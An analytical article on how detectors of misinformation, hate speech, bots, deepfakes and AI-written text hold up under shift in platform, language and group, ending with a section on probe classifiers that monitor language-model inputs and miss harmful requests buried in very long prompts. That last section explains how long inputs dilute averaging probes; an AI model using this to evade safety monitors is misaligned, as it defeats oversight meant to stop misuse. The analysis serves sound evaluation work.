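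The transfer accuracies are hard to judge because Mousavi and colleagues report no recall, false-positive rate or simple baseline for them. They describe about 20% of the Indian election data as misinformation. At that share, a program that called everything real would be 80% accurate, and a detector with no false alarms could reach 88.2% while missing 59% of the misinformation. The precision and recall in their in-domain tests are consistent with a test set that was about half misinformation, which would make 88.2% much more impressive, but they are also consistent with scores averaged over both classes.

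The data sets differ in platform and subject, but all contain short texts, some or all with images, and in each the system sorts the texts into real and fake. The system also uses other posts about the same event to classify each post, so its accuracy may be lower when only the first few posts have appeared.

None of the four tests deliberately held out a topic. Fakeddit covers subjects from politics to entertainment, so a detector trained on it has probably seen political claims much like those in the election data. The transfer from Fakeddit to COVID-19 tweets is more relevant, because those tweets centre on a theory, new in 2020, that linked the disease to 5G networks. Removing any overlapping subjects from the training data, then measuring recall and the false-positive rate on those tweets, would show whether the 87.8% reflects an ability to handle a new topic.

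## Does a detector work on another platform?

Platforms differ in who uses them, what slang those users write and how long a post can be. Many also alter uploaded files. *TrueFake* (2025) describes uploading 60,000 images to three platforms. Telegram compressed every image to the same JPEG quality, Facebook varied the quality from image to image, and X left small images unchanged.

Moderation changes which hateful posts are left for a detector to find. If a site already deletes posts with known slurs, most of the hateful posts that remain don't contain slurs, so a detector that relies on slurs will miss a larger share of hateful posts there than on an unmoderated site.

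Most tests of transfer between platforms compare data sets, which also differ in how researchers collected the items and what the labels mean. A detector can therefore score lower on a second data set for reasons unrelated to the platform.

### Different labels for the same post

Hate-speech collections, for example, differ in how they treat insults. The Davidson collection of 24,783 tweets has separate labels for hateful and merely offensive tweets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left out the offensive tweets, more than three-quarters of the collection, when using it to test hate-speech detectors. If those tweets were counted as harmless instead, a detector that flags every insult would have about 19,000 more false alarms.

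Relabelling a shared sample can show how much of a drop comes from the labels:

1. Draw a few hundred items at random from each data set and mix them.
2. Have the same annotators label all of them under one written definition, without telling them where each item came from.
3. Score the detector on each data set's items twice, against the original labels and against the new ones.

Suppose the detector's accuracy falls from 82% on the first data set to 65% on the second with the original labels, but only from 80% to 77% with the new labels. Differing labels then account for 14 of the 17 points. If accuracy instead fell from 81% to 66% with the new labels, the cause would lie in the items. An in-domain control (a detector trained on data from the new setting) can check whether the second set's items are harder for any detector.

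### Offensive comments on four Chinese platforms

Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, trained a detector on COLD, a collection of Chinese comments about race, gender and region. They then tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms: Weibo (microblogs), Xiaohongshu (lifestyle posts), Tieba (forums) and Zhihu (questions and answers). Their labels separated explicit insults from implicit ones, such as sarcasm without abusive words, but they counted both as offensive when scoring the detector.

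The false-positive rates below follow from the published scores. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every comment.

| Test data | Offensive | Implicit share of offensive | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 40% | – | 88% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Weibo | 33% | 51% | 34% | 11% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Xiaohongshu | 34% | 86% | 14% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
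| Tieba | 50% | 51% | 49% | 31% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Zhihu | 46% | 62% | 53% | 31% | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On all four platforms the detector had a lower F1 than the program that flags everything. It did worst on Xiaohongshu, where it missed 144 of 168 offensive comments. COLD had no comments from Xiaohongshu, but Xiaohongshu also had by far the largest share of implicit insults, so the low recall may be due more to the kind of offence than to the platform.

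The result for Weibo is more surprising, because COLD comes from Weibo and Zhihu. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in collection time, topics and preprocessing explain it. They collected the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments themselves, from trending topics, and took the Tieba and Zhihu comments from an existing data set, ToxiCN. The detector raised few false alarms on the two new collections and many on the two from ToxiCN. By one measure of how easily a classifier can tell two collections apart, the new Weibo comments were also much closer to Xiaohongshu's (0.45) than to COLD's (1.67). The study therefore can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the data source.

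### What low agreement does to a measured gap

Annotators agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of the Tieba comments, and on 77.5% overall. These rates probably come from a small subset, since 62.5% of 500 is not a whole number. A sample of 40 comments per platform would fit all three figures, and would leave the Tieba rate uncertain by about 15 points either way.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose there are only two labels, and each annotator independently gets a share e of them wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

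agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 62.5% then means that e is 25%, and agreement of 92.5% means that it is about 4%. Even a perfect detector would match one annotator's labels on only 75% of the Tieba comments, compared with 96% of the Zhihu comments. For a detector with true accuracy a, whose errors are unrelated to the annotators', the measured accuracy is:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The detector's measured accuracy was 59% on Tieba and 62% on Zhihu. Solving for a gives 68% and 63%, which reverses their order.

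The real effect is probably smaller, because a third person settled the disagreements, and some of them may have been about whether an insult was explicit or implicit, which doesn't affect the detector's score. Even so, labelling errors of this kind pull measured accuracy towards 50%, so a drop from a well-labelled data set to a badly labelled one looks larger than it is.

Ren and colleagues rechecked 192 of the 715 comments on which the detector and the labels disagreed, although they did not relabel COLD and the new comments together. The detector was wrong on 59% of the rechecked comments and the label on 18%, and the rest were borderline. If the same shares held for all 715, correcting the labels would raise the detector's accuracy across the four platforms from 64% to 71%. Its accuracy on COLD was about 82%, judging by the published error counts. The correction is biased in the detector's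 favour, because rechecking only disagreements misses wrong labels that match its answers. In a separate check of 106 comments, about 3% of labels were clearly wrong. Wrong labels therefore probably explain some of the drop, but not most of it.

The researchers also tried to improve the detector by running it on further comments from each platform, picking 400 that it had got wrong, and using most of them for more training. Recall rose to between 49% and 73%, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, to 33% and 30%. On three platforms, F1 was now slightly better than it would be if every comment were flagged, but on Xiaohongshu it was still worse.

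Training on hard comments raised the average F1 from 0.44 to 0.54, while training on the same number of random ones lowered it to 0.37. The paper attributes the gain to the comments' difficulty, but 44% of the hard comments were offensive, compared with 29% of the random ones. When the two training sets had the same size and the same share of offensive comments, the scores were 0.48 for hard comments and 0.41 for random ones, so most of the original advantage probably came from the mix of labels.

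### What synthetic training data change

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 survey by Wenjie Yin and Arkaitz Zubiaga, concluded that existing hate-speech detection models generalise poorly to unseen data. Arango and colleagues' results on SemEval are an earlier example. The performance of newer detectors still varies widely between datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 of 85% on a benchmark of machine-written hate speech but 56% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of human-written posts.

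One attempt to improve transfer used synthetic data. Eight language models wrote short monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, some of whom were modelled on posts from the forum 4chan. Six automatic judges voted on each text, and it was labelled hate speech if at least four of them voted that it was. The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

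The researchers trained existing models further on this set and tested them on four benchmarks, one machine-written and three human-written. The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, with the human-written benchmarks averaged:

| Model | Machine-written benchmark | Human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
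| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four were already hate-speech or toxicity detectors, and nearly all their improvement was on machine-written text. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost six points on the Davidson tweets, perhaps partly because it had already been trained on 13 hate-speech collections, which could have included similar tweets.

Llama-3.1-8B improved about equally on both kinds of text. It was a general language model with no special training for this task, so ordinary labelled posts might have helped it just as much. A comparison with an equal number of human-written examples would show whether the synthetic texts had any advantage beyond being cheap to produce.

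Synthetic data may be more useful when a topic is new and has few labelled posts. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts about six newer topics, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and trained three models on them. On a separate benchmark covering those topics, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose from 61% to 77%, and the two smaller models gained 7 and 12 points. This tests adaptation, since the researchers knew the topics in advance.

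### Bots and the way researchers found them

Sometimes a detector transfers badly because it has learned how its training data were collected. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found this in data sets of automated Twitter accounts, or bots. On the widely used cresci-2017 data, a single yes/no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, two percentage points below the best neural network. One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so all of them had tweeted the word.

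Other data sets had similar flaws. In twibot-2020, classifying accounts only by whether they were verified gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best model. The data set's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In caverlee-2011, the account's creation date was an important clue. Hays and colleagues suggest that this was a result of moderation, because Twitter and its users got rid of spam accounts quickly and those still available to collect were mostly new.

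Hays and colleagues then trained a more flexible classifier on all the data sets but one and tested it on the one left out. The classifier used only profile counts, such as followers and tweets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of humans correctly identified, was between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten data sets, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 77% to 84% on the other three, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. They conclude that adding more data sets collected in the same way is unlikely to help much.

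Collections of synthetic media can contain such clues too. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a large image benchmark. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the clue in video benchmarks can be the frame rate or file encoding.

### Deepfakes collected from social media

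After launch, detectors of synthetic media must also handle new generators, which leave different traces, and platform compression, which can erase those traces.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They tested three open-source detectors per medium, then trained each one further on 60% of the new data and tested it on the rest. They also tested commercial detectors. The first two columns of AUCs are averages over the three open-source detectors:

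| Medium | Older benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best after further training | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper reports relative drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although its own table gives about 41% for video. A detector that starts with a perfect score and drops by 48% does little better than guessing.

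Further training recovered much of the loss for video and audio, so the older training data were a large part of the problem. For example, two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. After further training, they were 5% less accurate.

The benchmark is probably harder than ordinary uploads, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial score for audio may be too high, because when a recording's source couldn't settle its label, the annotators called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

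Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, tested their own April 2026 detector on the same data. Its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly above the best commercial scores from 2024. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 24% of the fake videos. The test was easier than deployment in one respect, because the fakes were about two years old and the detector could have trained on newer generators.

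### Generators newer than the training data

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The test used 271 real clips and 2,420 generated clips of people speaking in public, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.94 on a recent set of face swaps and talking faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips.

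The drop combines two changes, since the detectors had learned to find altered faces and the new clips were entirely synthetic. For two detectors that analyse movement, the paper also reports separate scores for open and commercial generators. One scored 0.57 on the open generators and 0.35 on the commercial ones, so it usually rated the commercial fakes as less suspicious than real videos. The other scored 0.71 and 0.48. Differences in content may explain part of this gap, because only the open generators supplied official statements and clips made from a starting image.

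Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues describe the first figure as near chance, but viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

The pattern is similar for images. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 versions of published detectors on 12 data sets without retraining them. The best averaged 75% accuracy, and the detectors' rankings on some pairs of data sets were almost unrelated. On images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, average accuracy was between 18% and 30%. Those images are all synthetic, so these figures measure recall, not how often the detectors flagged real photographs.

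Regular retraining can help a detector keep up with new generators. BitMind runs a competition that rewards people for making fakes that current detectors miss, and uses the results as training data. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of their detector on fakes from generators that the oldest version had never seen. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. Later versions may have trained on fakes from some of those generators, so the gain reflects newer training data more than an ability to recognise unfamiliar fakes.

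### What repeated sharing removes

Apps compress a video again each time people share it from one to another. Liu and colleagues simulated this using compression settings measured from real uploads to six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X. They compressed 10,000 real and synthetic videos 1, 5, 10 or 20 times and tested 18 detectors on them.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector, WaveRep, caught only 14% of the fakes. If 1% of uploaded videos were synthetic, only about one in eight of its flags would be correct. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.69, but at the same false-positive rate it caught just 1.3% of the fakes, barely more than the 1% that guessing would catch.

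Separate experiments showed that extra compression and a change in generators and content affect different detectors. WaveRep, which detects fine traces that generators leave in the pixels, had an AUC of 0.93 before the extra compression, but this fell close to 0.5 within five rounds. The AUC of Skyra-RL, which uses a language model that can interpret images, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 when only the generators and content changed. Testing either detector on just one of these changes could make it look much more robust than it is.

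The researchers simulated the compression, which let them control the number of rounds. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) takes a more direct approach by sending 20,000 real and synthetic images through eight messaging and social platforms, two to six times each. It also includes photographs of the images displayed on screens, since people often share pictures that way.

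Some of the difficulty in the video benchmark comes from changes that ordinary sharing may not cause. To make the fakes harder for human viewers to spot, Liu and colleagues sped up or slowed down 40% of the videos and cropped 30%. The speed changes may have caused more errors in detectors that rely on movement, so the 15% ceiling may be too low for ordinary shared videos.

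## Does a detector work equally well across regions, languages and groups?

A detector can perform well on a platform overall but badly for some of its users. Checking for this requires a sample large enough to score the detector separately on each language, country or group, and the sample should keep the target's natural prevalence.

### HateDay

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a sample for hate speech. They started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and excluded retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, for a total of 240,000. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive (insults or swearing that do not attack a group) or neutral, and the majority decided the label. On average, 0.7% of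 tweets were hateful.

The HateDay study then tested publicly available hate-speech classifiers, Google's Perspective API and two small language models from 2024. For comparison, it ran the same detectors on existing academic data sets and on HateCheck, a suite of test sentences that target known difficulties. Native speakers wrote the contrasting hateful and non-hateful cases in HateCheck's multilingual version. Average precision across all detectors was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on HateDay.

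Average precision also differed widely between languages and countries. With the best detector for each language, it was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. By country, it was 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya.

### How much of each gap is arithmetic

Hateful tweets made up 1.7% of the Indian sample and 0.2% of the Kenyan one. Average precision is lower when hateful tweets are rarer, so some of the gap between the two countries would exist even if the detector worked equally well in both.

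A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose the scores of hateful and other tweets follow two normal curves of equal width. India's result then corresponds to a distance of about 2.2 standard deviations between the centres of the curves. Keeping that distance and changing only the prevalence gives the last column:

| Country | Prevalence | Measured average precision (95% interval) | Expected if detection were as good as in India |
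|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% (±5.8) | 43% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% (±3.4) | 25% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% (±1.3) | 19% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% (±6.1) | 15% |

Arithmetic therefore accounts for most of the 34-point gap between India and Kenya, and chance could account for the rest, because the Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets. The low American score is harder to explain. The Nigerian score was higher than expected, but it came from a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets, and Perspective scored only 8.6% there. The Nigerian classifier's interval also seems too narrow for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets, since Perspective's interval on the same tweets was ±6.5.

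The same arithmetic applies to the drop from HateCheck to HateDay. Perspective's average precision in English was 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on HateDay, where 0.4% of English tweets were hateful. Under the two-curve model, a detector that scores 10.1% at that prevalence would score about 90% on a test set that was half hateful. The drop is therefore weak evidence that detectors are worse at recognising hate in real tweets than in test sentences. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real-world performance, which is right about the precision moderators would see.

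Recall at a fixed false-positive rate would make the comparison fairer, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues come close to this by calculating how much of the hate moderators would find if they reviewed only the highest-scoring tweets. Nearly all tweets are harmless, so reviewing the top 10% is roughly the same as accepting a false-positive rate of 10%. At that level, moderators would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish, which Perspective does not support. If they reviewed only the top 1%, they would find 20% to 40% in most places. By this measure, results in most places are much more alike than they are by average precision, and the poor result in Turkish is a real failure.

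Measuring recall by country still requires enough hateful tweets. With 31 of them, a measured recall of 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The workload is also large, since 10% of one day's tweets was 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

### Offensive posts and unfamiliar targets

Tonneau and colleagues give two main reasons for the low scores. The first is that detectors confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, and on average they made up about a third of each sample's 50 highest-scoring tweets. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate speech to criticise it, and from replies that nobody could judge without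 the surrounding conversation.

The second reason is that the groups people attack on Twitter differ from the groups that academic data sets cover. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but few data sets include it. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best detector missed. Religious hate, which academic data sets cover well, made up 41% of hate in the Indian sample, and India had the highest score.

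To test this explanation, the researchers measured how closely the targets in academic data matched those in each HateDay sample. Average precision correlated strongly with this match (0.76) but not significantly with the amount of labelled data (−0.47). With only 12 samples, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Prevalence may also explain part of it, because India had both a good match and by far the most hate.

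### The same day with different labels

A larger study of the same day allows a better test. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, had annotators label 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own policy at the time. The policy covers attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender, and their summary of it does not mention political affiliation. Hate fell to 0.29% of tweets on average across languages. These are the best average precisions in both studies:

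| Language | HateDay | 2026 study | Prevalence, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 38% | 31% | 0.60% |
| Spanish | 34% | 28% | 0.32% |
| German | 19% | 12% | 0.25% |
| Portuguese | 15% | 21% | 0.11% |
| Indonesian | 11% | 8% | 0.12% |
| Arabic | 10% | 8% | 0.25% |
| English | 10% | 11% | 0.19% |
| Turkish | 7% | 2% | 0.50% |

The gap between European and non-European languages persists, at 21% against 6%, and prevalence can't explain it here because hate averaged 0.29% in both groups. But the division is crude. English, which has been studied far more than any other language, scored about as low as Arabic in both studies, and French and Spanish account for much of the European lead.

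The new labels also support the explanation about targets. If detectors do badly because they have seen little political hate, they should do better once political hate no longer counts as hate. Under the two-curve model, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the English score to about 6% and the German one to about 8%, but the measured scores were 11% and 12%. This is only suggestive, because the samples had just 58 and 74 hateful tweets.

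The country results show how much a gap can depend on the labels:

- India's score fell from 43% to 28%, about what the drop in prevalence from 1.7% to 0.56% would cause by itself.
- Nigeria's fell from 31% to 5%, although the drop in prevalence would have lowered it only to about 24%.

Nigeria fell from second place to last, behind Kenya (10%) and the United States (7%). The most likely cause is the change in the definition of hate. The HateDay guidelines partly matched those used to train the Nigerian classifier, which gave it an advantage that disappeared under Twitter's policy. The sample also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

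Annotator disagreement is a less convincing explanation for the language gaps. In the 2026 study, annotators agreed most on Turkish, which had the worst detection score, and least on Spanish, which had one of the best.

HateDay tested small language models, and its scoring method made it hard for them to rank tweets well. Each model answered "hateful" or "non-hateful" three times per tweet, so its score could take only four values. The 2026 study added OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which reached high recall only with very low precision. Detection was again particularly poor for non-European languages.

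GPT-5.1's low precision may be partly due to its prompt. Under those instructions, it had to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators followed a policy about direct attacks and incitement. GPT-5.1 is also no longer current, and newer models may do better, especially if they are given the annotators' written policy.

### How an average hides a group

Even within one country or language, a detector's overall score averages over many groups. Suppose a platform has 10,000 hateful posts, 9,500 in English and 500 in Swahili, and its detector catches 85% of the English posts and 20% of the Swahili ones. Overall recall is 82%, even though the detector misses most hateful posts in Swahili and gives Swahili speakers little protection. Measuring performance by subgroup means calculating recall and the false-positive rate for each group at the threshold the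 platform uses. A separate AUC for each group is not enough, because groups with the same AUC can have very different false-positive rates at a shared threshold, just as the malware detector did in different months.

Language labels can also be too coarse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a set of hate-speech collections in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers. Model performance on it depended heavily on the language. According to the same paper, people in multilingual societies often mix languages or write one in another's script, and most safety evaluations contain no such text. A platform could therefore test English and Hindi separately and learn little about how well its detector works on posts that combine them.

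Dialect is a well-known example of a gap between groups that begins with the training labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators of several widely used collections tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in.

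A test set with the original labels would hide most of this problem. If annotators wrongly mark a harmless tweet as offensive and the detector flags it, the test counts the flag as correct. A detector that judged the dialect correctly would instead appear to miss offensive tweets by its speakers, and the measured gap would come from errors in the labels. Having annotators who know the dialect relabel a sample from each group can distinguish these cases.

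### Non-native writers and AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem, and their false alarms can lead to accusations of cheating. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English-language exam. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023) reports an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 20% or so of the essays, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). The detectors almost never flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

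The suggested cause was low perplexity, or predictable wording, which many detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. People with a smaller English vocabulary also tend to write predictably. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their word choice. Detectors flagged more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified their word choice. This is evidence that wording affects detection, although ChatGPT's edits also made the human texts partly AI-written.

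The comparison between the two groups is weaker because Chinese exam candidates and American schoolchildren differ in age, task and topic as well as native language, and because 91 essays from one exam are a small sample.

Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, responded with its own test and reported no significant bias against English learners in documents of at least 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that the test did find a significant difference in shorter texts. A minimum length is a sensible precaution, because short texts give a detector less evidence. But Turnitin was testing its own product, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant. The Markup also describes an instructor who noticed that Turnitin's tool flagged international students' work more often, though one person's experience can't establish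 a rate.

A much larger study holds the author and the content fixed. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after editing by a native speaker. They ran 13 open detectors on both versions. About 105,000 of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, so they count almost any flag on these as a false positive. These are the rates for eight of the detectors:

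| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing by a native speaker reduced false positives on non-native writing for only three of the 13 detectors, which suggests that non-native wording isn't the main cause for most of them. For LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT, it increased false positives by six or seven points. Park and colleagues suggest that editing can make text more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors that rely on predictability. The effect of non-native writing therefore depends on the detector, so it is too general to say that AI detectors are biased against non-native writers.

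The highest rates mean little because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. A detector that flags every document has the wrong threshold. The lowest rates are also incomplete evidence, because the study included no AI-written texts and a detector that never flags anything would score 0%. The study also had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

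Recent commercial detectors seem to raise fewer false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on university admissions essays written before ChatGPT's release. The rates were higher per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays. If the rate were 0.5% per essay and the errors were independent, an applicant with four essays would have about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm.

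Those rates pool all applicants, so they could still hide a disadvantage for non-native writers. If 10% of applicants were non-native writers with a rate of 3%, and the rest had a rate of 0.2%, the pooled rate would be 0.48%. Universities hold old essays and usually know where applicants went to school, so they could check this directly.

The definition of "AI-written" may now matter more than the choice of detector. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label counted as AI use and less confident verdicts were also accepted. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero 38% to 49%. These flags are false positives if a university allows such editing, but correct if it forbids any use of AI. The paper adds that the risk of being flagged is greater for English learners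 who use AI to translate their own work, so a rule that treats translation like ghostwriting would produce a gap between groups even if the detector identified AI wording perfectly.

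## Do classifiers that monitor language models hold up in production?

Companies that offer language models run detectors on users' requests to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The detector is often a second language model that classifies the same text. A probe uses far less compute, but its error rates can change drastically when requests are longer than those in its training data.

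### What a probe computes

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. The simplest kind of probe, a classifier that reads these activations, multiplies each number in a token's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives that token a score. A mean linear probe then averages the scores. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens at one layer and w is the list of weights:

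probe score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A probe adds only its own arithmetic, because the model already computes the activations to answer the request. Checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind case study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes had a similar overall error to a language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

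Real traffic includes whole code repositories, conversations with many turns, and requests from products such as coding assistants and document search. Training data are usually narrower. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) note in *LongGuard* that developers train and test safety classifiers almost entirely on short text.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Gemini models have since replaced. They used these data:

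| Kind of input | Training | Validation (to set the threshold) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary coding requests | no | no | yes |
| Short harmful requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful multi-turn conversations | yes | no | yes |
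| Long harmful requests | no | no | yes |

The study also tested deliberate attempts to evade detection, which are a different problem from ordinary shift.

Even the short ordinary requests differed between columns. The training requests came from one Google product and the others from another. None of the validation requests involved coding, while all the test requests did. The long prompts combined a short request with public code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

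The researchers used the validation data to choose each probe's threshold, minimising a weighted average of its error rates in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed harmful requests. Choosing the threshold on the test distribution would have fitted it to that particular mix of requests, which a developer can't do before launch. Thresholds often work badly on new data even when the probe still ranks harmful requests above ordinary ones, so a realistic test has to include that source of error.

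The mean linear probe missed 14% of short harmful requests and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which averages across tokens but gives more weight to those it has learned to treat as relevant, missed 10% of the short requests and 88% of the long ones. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long harmful requests, with the mean linear probe catching two. The paper says in one place that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but this one raised none on 812 long harmless prompts.

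A developer who looked only at a summary score could easily have missed the failure on long inputs. Under an earlier weighting of the errors, an attention probe that missed 92% of long harmful requests had an overall error of 0.94%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed only 6% of those requests but had a higher overall error, 1.32%. Attention probes were also among the best designs on a separate group of data sets with no shift between training and test, so a developer who relied on those scores could have picked a design that fails on long inputs.

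### Why averaging fails and what the repairs cost

Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of +4 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. If 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens belong to the harmful request, the average is:

(100 × 4 − 100 × 1) / 200 = 1.5

With the same 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, it is:

(100 × 4 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1.0

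That is almost the score of a harmless prompt. Attention weights help, but they must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Even if each harmful token had a thousand times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens would have only 10% of the total weight, and the weighted average would be −0.5.

Taking a maximum instead of an average fixes this. A window probe averages the scores within each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores +4 however long the prompt is. A maximum probe scores every token under several learned rules, takes the highest score under each rule and adds these scores together.

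But a longer prompt also gives harmless text more chances to score highly by accident. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If one harmless window in a million scored above the threshold, about 9% of such prompts would cause a false alarm, compared with 0.002% of 200-token prompts.

The measured error rates show this trade-off:

| Detector | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, multi-turn |
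|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Window probe (with attention weights) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Maximum probe | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Maximum probe with 20 scoring rules | 10% | 0% | 82% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |
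| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% | 27% |

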